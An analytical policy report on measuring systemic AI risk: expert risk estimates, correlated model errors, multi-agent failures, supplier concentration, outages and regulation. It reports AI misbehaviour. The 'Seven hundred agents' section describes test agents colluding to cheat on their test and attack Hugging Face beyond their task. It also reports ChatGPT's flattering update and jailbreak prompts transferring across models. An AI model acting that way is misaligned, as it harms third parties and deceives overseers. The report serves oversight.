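Without a useful loss record, an assessor has to ask people who know the subject. A first step is to list what could go wrong. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) draws on 86 documents selected from 1,781. It sorts the dangers they describe into 13 categories, ranging from loss of control to environmental damage, and lists 50 sources of these risks. The categories are in alphabetical order, and the paper deliberately does not judge whether any of them is plausible, so a provider can use the list to check for gaps but not to decide what to worry about first.

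Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts whether 27 safety measures would be effective against four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, weapons of mass destruction, and discrimination. The most popular measure was reporting incidents and sharing information about security threats, which 70% to 91% of the experts agreed would work, depending on the risk. Agreement ranged from 62% to 87% for independent audits before release, and from 51% to 78% for fixed limits that would halt development or release.

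The percentages show how many experts agreed that a measure would reduce a risk, not how large the reduction would be. If 70 of the 76 experts thought that incident reports would cut a risk by just 1%, agreement would still be 92%. The experts also had to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that competent regulators oversaw them, conditions that are often hard to meet. Only six of the 76 experts (7.9%) worked in industry.

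The AI Act and the Code of Practice now call for two of the measures the experts favoured, incident reports and assessments before release. The survey cannot show how much this has improved safety. Since 2025, researchers have tried to quantify such effects.

### Multiplying guesses about cyberattacks

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) explains that experts have to estimate what a cybersecurity benchmark score means for actual attacks, because no benchmark shows this and there are few historical cases to learn from. The American nuclear regulator also uses expert estimates to assess the risk of accidents at power plants.

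The most detailed attempt is by Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They built models of nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. In each,

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 criminal groups each make ten attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim €1 million. The expected harm is €50 million a year. Now suppose AI raises the number of groups to 150, the attempts per group to 12, the chance of success to 8% and the cost of each success to €1.2 million. The expected harm rises to €173 million a year, about three and a half times as much, although no single factor has doubled.

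An attacker has to complete several steps, such as breaking in and then moving from one computer to the next, so the chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step. If there are five steps and the attacker has an 80% chance of completing each, the attack succeeds 33% of the time. If AI raises the chance at each step to 90%, the attack succeeds 59% of the time.

Murray and colleagues first estimated each factor for attackers without AI, using past cases and data on threats. They then asked cybersecurity experts what the factor would be if attackers had an AI model that could solve a particular benchmark task. Of the 43 experts they approached, nine agreed to take part. For a single scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business, each expert had to make 50 estimates. For each, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their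 confidence that the truth lay within that range. The experts then discussed their answers and made all the estimates again.

The experts agreed more closely on probabilities than on quantities such as the number of attackers, and they disagreed more about quantities as the benchmark tasks got harder. Some answers were careless. One expert apparently ignored the figure for attackers without AI and gave a value a third as large, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. Experts whose estimates are far from the group's average should report wide ranges, but some hardly did. The correlation between an expert's distance from the average and the width of their range varied from 0.08 to 0.8.

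The nine experts did not have time to do this for every scenario, so Murray and colleagues used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five experts for the other eight. In the ransomware scenario, the only one with both kinds of estimate, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their quantities were up to 70% lower. Because these gaps multiplied, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in places more than ten times as large. Eight of the nine results therefore depend on simulated experts, whose estimates were much lower than the human ones in the only direct comparison. The human experts may have been wrong, however. Their average was higher than three-quarters of the outcomes in their own distribution, so a few very large estimates accounted for much of it, as a few extreme losses had done in the AMA.

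The AI models of October 2025 increased expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios and decreased it in two. The decreases are probably not evidence that AI protects anyone. Murray and colleagues attribute them partly to the simulated experts' belief that AI tools would hinder a skilled attacker, and partly to an artefact that arose because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which cut off the worst outcomes and lowered the average. All these results are now dated, because they assumed a model that could solve one in eight of the tasks on BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities, and models have since taken over a hardened network without help.

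Nagaraj and Lee apply similar arithmetic to a single AI agent, multiplying the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its "blast radius", or how much the action affects. Multiplying averages underestimates the average loss when the factors rise together. Suppose that on half of all days an agent has access to one account and makes no mistakes. On the other days it has access to 99 accounts and a 2% chance of damaging all of them. Its average risk of a mistake is 1% and its average reach is 50 accounts. Multiplying these gives a daily loss of 0.5 accounts, but the true average is 0.99.

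Like value-at-risk, these expected values do not show whether the harm would occur all at once, so a systemic assessment would also need to estimate how many victims a single flaw could expose.

### Whether rough numbers are worth having

The Code of Practice accepts qualitative estimates, so a provider can call a risk "low" without stating how many attackers it expects, and then base its release decision mainly on capability tiers. Murray and colleagues object that a company that does this cannot tell how much its safeguards reduce the risk, or whether they are enough.

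Numerical estimates make it easier to see where people disagree. Two experts who both call a risk "moderate" may think they agree, even though one expects 50 successful attacks and the other 5,000. Once they write down all four factors, they may find that they differ only about the number of attackers, which somebody could investigate. A provider could also compare two safeguards by how much each lowers the estimate.

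The objection is that the product looks far more precise than the four factors multiplied to get it. If each factor is typically wrong by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, the result is typically wrong by a factor of four. If all four errors are in the same direction, it is wrong by a factor of sixteen. A board that reads "€173 million" may overlook this uncertainty. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

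An AI provider that wants to release a model benefits from a low risk estimate and, like the AMA banks, would choose its own assumptions. The Federal Reserve has no such incentive, but even its estimates can depend on the wrong things. Its *Operational Risk Model*, part of its stress test, scales past losses by a bank's total assets, so projected losses can change because the bank holds more cash.

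One remedy is to ask banks for less extreme figures and penalize bad estimates. *Forward-looking and Incentive-compatible Operational Risk Capital Framework* (Migueis, 2017) proposes that each bank estimate the loss it expects to exceed once in twenty years, hold twice that amount in capital, and hold more later if its losses exceed the estimate. In the paper's example, a bank that reports honestly holds $8.3 billion on average, while one that reports zero holds $9.4 billion. This assumes that the bank cares as much about holding capital later as about holding it now.

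The AI Office could apply this principle to the inputs of a catastrophe estimate, though not to the estimate itself, since it might wait decades for a single result. Providers could estimate how many criminal groups will use their models next year, or how often an attack will get past a safeguard, and the Office could compare those estimates with what happened. It could reasonably require such estimates, given as ranges with their assumptions stated, but it would be unreasonable to decide whether a model is safe to release from the final combined figure alone. If two providers gave figures ten times apart for the same kind of attack, the Office would know which assumption to question first.

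## Experiments on AI models: shared errors and spread between agents

Nagaraj and Lee had to assume values for how often AI models fail together and how easily failure passes from one agent to the next. Researchers can measure versions of both in controlled tests. Models from different companies fail on the same questions far more often than chance would predict, and switching to another company's model helps less than one might hope. The evidence on spread is more limited. Groups of agents often do worse than a single agent, but experiments have given conflicting results on whether agents copy one another more than people do.

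### How often the backup fails too

Suppose two models each fail on 2% of tasks, and both fail on 1%. If their failures were independent, both would fail on only 2% × 2% = 0.04% of tasks, so they fail together 25 times as often as they would if independent. The second model fails on half of the tasks that the first one fails, so a hospital that kept it as a backup would find it wrong half the times it was needed.

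At least two explanations for why the models fail together fit these figures. It could be that 4% of tasks are hard and each model has an independent 50% chance of failing a hard one. Or it could be that every model fails the same 1% of tasks, and each also fails a separate 1% of its own. Both explanations give the same figures for any two models, but they differ once the hospital adds more. With ten models, all of them would fail together on about 0.004% of tasks in the first case and 1% in the second. A supervisor who had tested models only in pairs could not tell whether extra backups were worth having.

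Two models can also fail on the same case without making the same error. If one model omits a patient's allergy and the other gets a dose wrong, both have failed, but a nurse who compares the two summaries will see that something is wrong. If both omit the allergy, the summaries agree and nobody has a reason to look again. Joint failure is therefore the right measure when one model serves as a backup for another, while identical errors matter more when one model checks the other's work.

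### Identical mistakes

Concern about algorithms making identical mistakes predates ChatGPT. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) studied what happens when many employers screen applicants with the same algorithm, a situation they called algorithmic monoculture. Bommasani and colleagues (2022) examined whether systems built from shared components reject the same people everywhere.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models make the same errors, using their answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. If they had chosen at random among the wrong answers, they would have matched 33% and 13% of the time.

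Models shared more of their mistakes when they came from the same company or were more accurate. According to the paper's regression, two models of average accuracy from different companies would share about 60% of their wrong answers on the first leaderboard, and about 74% if each were one standard deviation more accurate. Kim and colleagues report that a parallel study, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025), also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

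Some of this similarity may come from the questions. A good model makes few errors, and those may be on questions with one especially plausible wrong answer. Answer keys also contain mistakes, and a faulty key marks all the best models wrong for giving the same correct answer.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 employers each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the employers ranked people at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. If they all used the same model, 75% would get none. When each employer picked a model at random, about 20% still got none. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit, so not all of this agreement is error. But using different models did not make the employers' decisions independent.

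### Questions that defeat every model

Two studies from 2026 counted how often a whole group of models fails on the same question. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The answer that most of 100 people had chosen counted as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. They all gave the same wrong answer on 29 of these items and split between the two wrong answers on the other 22.

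Kohli converts the correlation between the models' errors into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × φ)

where n is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between two models' errors. With nine models and a φ of 0.39, the panel is worth about 2.2 independent votes, and no number of extra models with the same correlation could raise that above 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and its best single member 71.8%. The test was a hard one, because Kohli drew a third of the items from those on which people disagreed most, so some of the "errors" are defensible readings.

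Mathematics leaves less room for interpretation. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 competition problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 models failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. Chen then fitted a Gaussian copula to the joint failures of every pair of models. This function, which dealers used to price pools of loans before 2008, predicted that all 67 would fail on only 2.3% of the problems. A copula that allows for tail dependence predicted 2.6%.

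Both predictions were too low because all the models failed on some of the same problems, as in the second explanation of the backup example. Chen proves that for three or more models, no statistic calculated from pairs can determine how often they all fail. A copula fitted to pairs is accurate for two models by construction, but it increasingly underestimates joint failure as models are added.

The estimate rests on only 17 problems, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Chen ran the test in June 2026, and stronger models released since then may solve some of the 17. Question format also made a large difference. When Chen set 79 science questions as multiple choice, at least one model got each of them right, but when the models had to write their own answers, all of them failed on the same ten. With dozens of models choosing among a few options, at least one will usually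 guess correctly. Multiple-choice leaderboards may therefore understate joint failure in open-ended work such as summarising patients' notes.

Unlike the studies of loans between banks, these tests need no confidential records. Chen's reported experiments cost about $270.

### Does another company's model help?

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, split joint failure into a part that chance explains and a part due to correlation:

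joint failure = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. They gave true and false claims to 15 models whose weights anyone can download. They then used probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, to read off whether each model treated a claim as true. With only two possible verdicts, two models that are both wrong have made the same mistake.

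With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint failure on false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second kind, joint failure rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models from other families were sometimes less accurate, which offset part of the benefit. Joint failure ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a buyer would learn far more from testing a particular pair than from checking that its models came from different companies.

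The benefit of variety could be larger when errors are rare. If both models have an error rate of 20%, the formula gives a joint failure rate of 9.8% at a correlation of 0.36 and 8.2% at 0.26, a reduction of about a sixth. If both have an error rate of 2%, the joint failure rate falls from 0.75% to 0.55%, a reduction of about a quarter, because very few of the joint failures are then due to chance. This assumes that the correlation stays the same as models become more reliable, which the results on accuracy from Kim and colleagues give some reason to doubt.

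### Attacks that work on several models

Attackers can deliberately look for weaknesses that models share. Security researchers have repeatedly found that a prompt that defeats one model's safeguards can also work on other companies' models, even if they developed it on a model that anyone can download. Success varies widely between attacks and models, and it often drops once providers train their models to resist a known attack, so there is no single transfer rate to put into a formula.

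The rate can still decide whether an outbreak spreads. In the earlier example, the branching ratio was 2 and an outbreak could reach 80% of the fleet. Suppose the company now runs half its agents, chosen at random, on a second model. If the attack never works on that model, the ratio drops to 1 and a large outbreak cannot happen. If the attack works half as well on the second model as on the first, the ratio is 1.5 and an outbreak can still reach about 54% of the fleet. Nagaraj and Lee count a mix of models as protection only to the extent that it stops an attack from transferring.

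Testers could measure this the same way as the backup's failures, by counting how many of the attacks that succeed against one model also succeed against another. They would have to repeat the count whenever a provider updated its model.

### Teams that do worse than one agent

Agents can also fail as a group when nobody attacks them. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming jobs to a single agent and to a team of nine running on the same model. One job was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

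The share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent when they ran on Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models in the experiment. The gap was about one point with the older Sonnet 4.6. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at three points, on a second job, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. Results from testing one agent are therefore of little use in predicting how a team will behave, and even a team's results on one job are a poor predictor of its results on another.

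Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each agent finished its own part, and often none of them tested the assembled program or fixed the harm it would do. These lapses statistically accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis job, but the link was much weaker in the news job. A language model identified the lapses from transcripts. It had to support every label with a quotation, but it knew how each run had ended, which could have biased its labels.

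Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most dependable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the safety of the whole program and have the team's manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work. Governments created macroprudential authorities for a similar reason, to oversee the stability of the financial system as a whole. All five models were Anthropic's, so the remedy may not work as well with other developers' models.

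*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that work for different people. In one setting, agents working for 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all the researchers' jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for a single agent acting for all the researchers. As teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents grew from 4 to 16, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 82% to 25%.

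Messaging between agents was essential in one setting and harmful in another. Without messages, the Opus 5 teams sharing a computing budget achieved only 7% of the best result. But in a simulated clinic, where agents competed for appointments in a full calendar, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81% of cases without messages and 70% with them. The clinic's agents could all read shared patient notes, so they could exchange information without messages. Better instructions about urgent bookings raised the messaging team's success to 95%, above the 84% achieved by a single agent. The messaging team's lower initial success was therefore at least partly due to how it was designed, though agents working for separate users will not always have someone to write common instructions for them.

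These experiments show that groups can fail even if no member passes a fault to another. Neither provides a branching ratio. To estimate one, a researcher would have to compromise a single agent and count how many others went wrong as a result.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) shows a simple way this can happen. Nine identical agents had to choose between service A, which could complete six jobs, and service B, which could complete two. They could not see one another's choices, but all had learned that A had recently worked. When all nine chose A, they completed six jobs and left B idle. If each had chosen A with 81% probability, they would have completed 7.3 jobs on average. Each agent's conclusion was reasonable, but together they overcrowded A. Traders who all sold on the same bad news would have a similar problem, even if none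 copied the others.

### Do agents follow the crowd?

Herding means following other people's choices instead of one's own information. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) repeated classic laboratory studies of investors with language models in place of people. Participants had private information about an asset and could see what the market was doing. Nagaraj and Lee report that the models followed their private information in 61% to 97% of decisions, compared with 46% to 51% for people.

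Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. They adapted a 2006 experiment in which people chose unfamiliar songs to download. Each AI agent picked four of 48 titles, read the lyrics, and recommended any songs it liked. Some populations could see how often earlier agents had recommended each song, while in others every agent chose alone.

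When agents saw the counts, their recommendations moved away from those of agents choosing alone. Averaged over 13 models, this shift was about nine times as large as the shift among people when the songs appeared in random order, and four times as large when the most popular songs came first. In 15 of the 16 human groups, later choices moved back towards the songs that people liked when choosing alone, but the AI populations showed no consistent correction.

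Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. An investor with private information can weigh it against what others are doing, whereas an agent choosing among 48 unfamiliar titles has little information beyond others' choices. Buying what others have bought in a real market also usually means paying a higher price, while recommending a popular song has no such drawback. Hashemi and colleagues' comparison with people is also loose, because the people in 2006 listened to recordings and the agents read lyrics.

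The choice of model also matters. In the song experiment, more capable models herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human result when the songs were ranked by popularity. *Machine Spirits* (2026), which simulated markets of six traders each, also found that models differ widely, and it suggests that earlier experiments may have made AI markets look calm because they used too few kinds of agent. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that AI traders show many familiar human biases but act on their stated expectations more consistently than people do. If many AI traders expected the same crash, fewer of them might hesitate to sell than human traders would.

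A survey of AI trading agents, *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), cites further evidence that models copy analysts' ratings when their prompts include them. It concludes that nobody has tested which tendency would be stronger in a live market. Nagaraj and Lee's conjecture that agents defer to one another more under stress is also untested.

More accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes but seem less easily swayed by a crowd, so greater capability affects the theory's two quantities differently. As models improve, a supervisor could see agents copy each other less while their exposure to the same errors grows.

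### From common errors to rare disasters

Benchmarks mostly record frequent, minor failures, which are a poor basis for estimating tail dependence (the tendency of rare, serious failures to occur together). Suppose two models each make a dangerous error once in 10,000 cases, and the second fails in half the cases where the first does. They will fail together once in 20,000 cases. A benchmark of 1,000 questions would almost certainly miss this, and a tester would need about 200,000 cases to see ten joint failures.

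Extrapolating from common errors to rare ones is unsafe, as it is with share prices. The Gaussian and t copulas gave only moderately different estimates for the worst 5% of days, but their estimates for the worst 0.1% differed about fivefold. Similarly, two pairs of AI models could look much alike on an ordinary benchmark but behave very differently in an emergency.

Benchmarks also tend to give every error the same weight, so a wrong date counts as much as a fatal dose. They present questions one at a time under normal conditions, whereas a disaster might begin with a faulty update, or with an epidemic that fills every hospital's notes with symptoms the models have rarely seen. Either could raise every model's error rate in the same week, even if the models' mistakes had little in common in normal weeks.

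AI testers can deliberately create bad conditions, which bank supervisors cannot do with real banks. They could run the same patients' notes through two models with missing records, hostile instructions or too little time, and measure how often the second fails when the first does. If that share rose from 50% to 90% in a simulated epidemic, a hospital using the second model as a backup would know that the backup was nearly useless when most needed. The test would cover only emergencies the testers had thought of, and it would not show how likely they were.

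## Deployed AI: dependence, outages and incidents

Laboratory tests can show that two models share faults, but not how many hospitals or banks rely on those models, and the evidence on that is thinner. Surveys suggest that many firms use the same few suppliers, and since 2024 several technical failures have each stopped work at many businesses at once. In July 2026 about 700 AI agents joined an attack on the company Hugging Face, after encouraging and helping one another through messages. Financial authorities have begun to supervise some of the suppliers that banks share, but nobody has mapped which organisations depend on which AI models.

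### Few suppliers, many customers

In 2024 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) asked British financial firms who supplied their AI. Outside companies had built a third of the firms' AI applications, up from 17% two years earlier. The three most common suppliers in each category made up 73% of the cloud suppliers that firms named, 44% of the model suppliers and 33% of the data suppliers. These shares are based on how often firms named a supplier, so a bank that drafts emails with a model counts as much as one that screens payments with it. They may also understate dependence on the cloud, because two model suppliers can run on the same company's computers.

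Cecchetti and colleagues, the ESRB's scientific advisers, ranked the features of AI that could worsen systemic risk. They put the difficulty of monitoring AI first, the small number of providers second and the similarity of models third. Having few providers creates single points of failure, and similar models can lead their users to make the same mistake or trade.

The ranking is a judgement based on few measurements. The advisers report that 13% of EU companies outside finance used some form of AI in 2024, up from 8% a year earlier. The share was above 25% in Denmark and Sweden and below 4% in Greece, Hungary, Poland, Bulgaria and Romania. The survey did not count employees who used AI without their employer's approval, and its figures cover many kinds of AI other than general-purpose models. They also do not show how many companies use the same model.

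### Models descended from other models

Even a list of models can hide dependence, because many of them are modified versions of a few others. A developer can download an existing model and fine-tune it, or train it further on a smaller set of examples. If forty software companies fine-tune the same model to summarise patients' notes, a hospital can choose among forty products that may all have inherited the same flaw.

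Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced such family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that they varied widely in size and shape. Models in the same family had more in common than unrelated ones, and two models fine-tuned from the same parent tended to resemble each other more than either resembled the parent. However, the researchers compared the models' descriptions, such as their licences and languages, not their answers. A supervisor can therefore use a family tree to choose which models to test for a shared flaw, but not to determine whether fine-tuning has removed it.

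Models further down the family tree are less well documented. Fine-tuned models tended to have shorter descriptions than their parents, with more text taken from templates. Developers may also fail to name the parent. A model trained on another model's answers does not count as its child, although it could have picked up some of the same mistakes. Outsiders often have no family tree for models that companies keep on their own servers.

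### What outages reveal about dependence

An outage is a kind of natural experiment. It removes a service from some organisations but not others, so we can see who depended on it and how quickly they recovered.

The security firm CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update on 19 July 2024 and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then about 8.5 million Windows computers had crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike reported six days later that about 97% of the computers running its software were working again. The insurer Parametrix estimated the direct losses of America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion, including about $1.9 billion in healthcare and $1.15 billion in banking. Parametrix sells cover against technical failures, so it has an interest in large figures, but the damage was undoubtedly serious.

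Those 8.5 million machines were less than 1% of all Windows computers, but the failure was so damaging because many of them were in hospitals, banks and airports. Customers could not switch to a rival product, since nobody could install one on a computer that would not start. They had to rely on their own ability to repair machines, which varied a good deal. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while American Airlines, hit by the same update, recovered much faster.

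On 20 October 2025 a software fault at Amazon's data centres in Virginia erased the internet address of a database service, so other programs could not find it. Amazon restored the address in about three hours, but services that relied on the database had developed their own problems, and full recovery took about 15 hours. Downdetector, a website that collects complaints about outages, received more than 17 million reports. The failure also affected numerous financial firms in Britain, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*.

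How easily customers can replace a supplier depends on how much time they have. Amazon has large competitors in cloud computing, but a company cannot move its databases to one of them in an afternoon unless it has prepared to do so, and most of Amazon's customers had to wait. If a supplier has 30% of the market, a company planning next year's contract might have plenty of alternatives, while a hospital that needs a patient's record now might have none.

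Google's cloud service failed in London exactly a year later. Ingham (2026), in *Google Cloud outage in London hits Revolut, Lloyds and DPD*, reports that a power failure caused the outage, which also affected customers of the property website Rightmove. At the digital bank Revolut, services including card payments and cash withdrawals stopped working fully, according to The Straits Times' *Google Cloud services face outage in London* (2026). Neely (2026), in *Revolut and the Google Cloud outage*, notes that the power failed in only one of Google's "zones", the separate groups of data centres that make up a region. Cloud companies offer several zones so that a customer can keep going when one fails, but Revolut was still having problems at five in the afternoon. Neely, an adviser on technology contracts, contrasts Revolut with its competitor Monzo, which has built an entirely separate backup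 bank. Two customers of the same supplier can therefore have very different chances of surviving its failure, depending on what preparations each has paid for.

None of these failures was systemic in the banking sense, because the financial system kept working. In *Strengthening the crisis-preparedness community in an interconnected world*, a speech published by the FSB, the head of the EU authority that handles failing banks described how a worse failure could be systemic. If a technical failure corrupts a bank's records while customers are withdrawing their money, officials may not know whether the bank has enough cash left. They would have to choose between closing a bank that might be sound and waiting while its condition worsens.

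### When the backup fails on the same day

Outages of AI services have also revealed shared dependencies that customers could not easily see. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which protects websites and directs their traffic, left many people unable to reach either OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. The two companies compete and train their own models, but both websites relied on Cloudflare, so someone who kept one chatbot as a backup for the other could have lost access to both.

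ChatGPT, Claude and the AI search engine Perplexity also went down on the same day in June 2024. Journalists suggested that people leaving ChatGPT had overloaded the other two. The hospitals that all planned to switch to one provider would have risked overloading it in the same way. But a shared supplier or a coincidence would have looked the same to users, so the episode is only weak evidence that providers might lack spare capacity.

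A model can also fail without going offline. In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, so that it endorsed bad ideas and encouraged people's anger. OpenAI began to withdraw the update about three days later. The update had done well in standard evaluations and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so the flaw was a very large common exposure. OpenAI could correct it centrally because everyone was using its servers. If other companies had built the flawed version into products on their own computers, each would have had to replace it separately.

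Users noticed the flattery quickly because it was in every conversation. They would be much slower to notice a model that omitted a drug allergy from one in every ten thousand notes. Records of outages and public complaints therefore give a skewed picture of common exposure, because they contain mostly failures that were immediately obvious.

These cases also cannot show how often such failures happen. They are well known because they did a lot of damage, and there is no matching list of supplier faults that customers coped with. All the outages were short, so we cannot tell from what happened in Virginia or London whether a hospital that can manage on paper for 15 hours could do so for two weeks.

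### Seven hundred agents

The attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case of harmful behaviour spreading among AI agents. On 8 July 2026 OpenAI started a series of cybersecurity tests with tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to have no contact with one another. A mistake in the test made some of their tasks impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what followed. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation.

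That evening one agent left the first message in a place that others could read. More than 50 agents found it within a few hours. About 1,200 eventually took part, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. At first they mostly asked one another for help, but they soon turned to ways of cheating on the test. On 11 July some began to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored, and by that afternoon about 700 had joined in. Many joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face.

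This looks like contagion, because the agents acted on what they read and together reached goals that none could have reached alone. But common exposure also played a large part, since most of the agents were copies of one internal model, many had the same kind of impossible task, and they looked for help in the same place. Some might have attacked Hugging Face without any message from another agent. To find out, OpenAI would have to repeat the tests in a sealed environment with the messages blocked and count how many agents still attempted the attack.

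It would be wrong to conclude from Nagaraj and Lee's formula for outbreaks that slightly weaker links between agents could have prevented the incident. If 20,000 agents were running, the 1,200 that made contact were 6% of them, which corresponds to a branching ratio of about 1.03, barely above the threshold of 1. But the formula assumes that agents pass a problem along separate links and that the outbreak runs its course. Here the agents all read the same message board, so one message could reach hundreds of them, and activity fell after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. Nobody knows how many more would have joined if the runs had continued.

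The structure resembled a banking network with a powerful core. One agent acted as coordinator and, while active, sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Agents that received them often passed tasks on to others. Of 30 agents METR examined at random, nine had at some point received work traceable to the coordinator. Removing that agent early might have slowed the others, though another could have taken its place.

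The attack also involved more than one model. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary of the same inquiry, estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. The behaviour could therefore cross from one model to another, but this figure doesn't show how easily. GPT-5.6 Sol was about as likely to join in as the internal model if it ran 5% of the agents, but far less likely if it ran half of them. An investigator would need to know how many agents ran on each model. Both models came from OpenAI, so the attack provides no evidence about spread between companies.

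METR's account also has limits. Its team spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could investigate and was allowed to remove confidential information. The team had about 1,300 transcripts, far too many to read, so it used AI agents to help analyse them, and the agents often made mistakes. METR acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in had influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its conclusions. The broad counts are probably sound because they are based on a large record of messages, but the inquiry did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or how far the attackers got.

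The attack confirms the limits of testing a single agent, which the experiments with teams had suggested. The Code of Practice already lists a model's interactions with other AI systems as a possible source of systemic risk, so the AI Office could reasonably expect tests with many agents at once. It should also ask for evidence that agents are really separate. OpenAI's agents were nominally in tens of thousands of groups of one, which would have made an outbreak impossible in Nagaraj and Lee's model. Customer numbers would not have been a sign of the danger either, because the main model was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release.

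A regulator also needs to hear about such cases. Whether the break-in meets the AI Act's definition of a serious incident is debatable, and a near miss clearly would not. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log them systematically and to have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. Banks' loss records had to cover many firms before anyone could learn much from them, and the same is likely true of AI incident logs. If the AI Office set the scope of an inquiry, the company under investigation could not choose the dates it covers.

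### Supervising the suppliers

Financial authorities have gone further than AI regulators in dealing with shared suppliers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets them designate a technology company as critical to the financial sector. They consider how many financial firms depend on it, how important those firms are, whether the firms use it for critical functions, and how hard it would be to replace. The authorities also count indirect dependence through subcontractors. IMF, BIS and FSB staff proposed much the same criteria for banks in 2009. The AI Act's criteria leave out substitutability.

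The authorities have designated 19 companies as critical technology providers to the financial sector, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Bloomberg and IBM, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*. The European supervisors can inspect these companies and fine them for withholding information. The supervisors can only recommend changes to a company's services, but national authorities can, as a last resort, order financial firms to stop using the company.

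Britain has a similar regime. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) names the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle as the first four, with oversight from 13 July 2026. The Treasury added five more in November, including Bloomberg and the asset manager BlackRock (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). The regime could hardly have prevented the power failure at Google's London data centres, which came just over three months after oversight began, but regulators can now ask Google directly why one zone affected so many banks.

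None of the EU's 19 designated companies or Britain's first four mainly develops AI models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to such models through their clouds, so supervisors can reach part of the AI supply chain through them, but not the models that banks buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. The law does not prevent the authorities from designating an AI company, and they will have good reason to do so if banks come to depend on one for payments or trading.

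### The warnings of 2026

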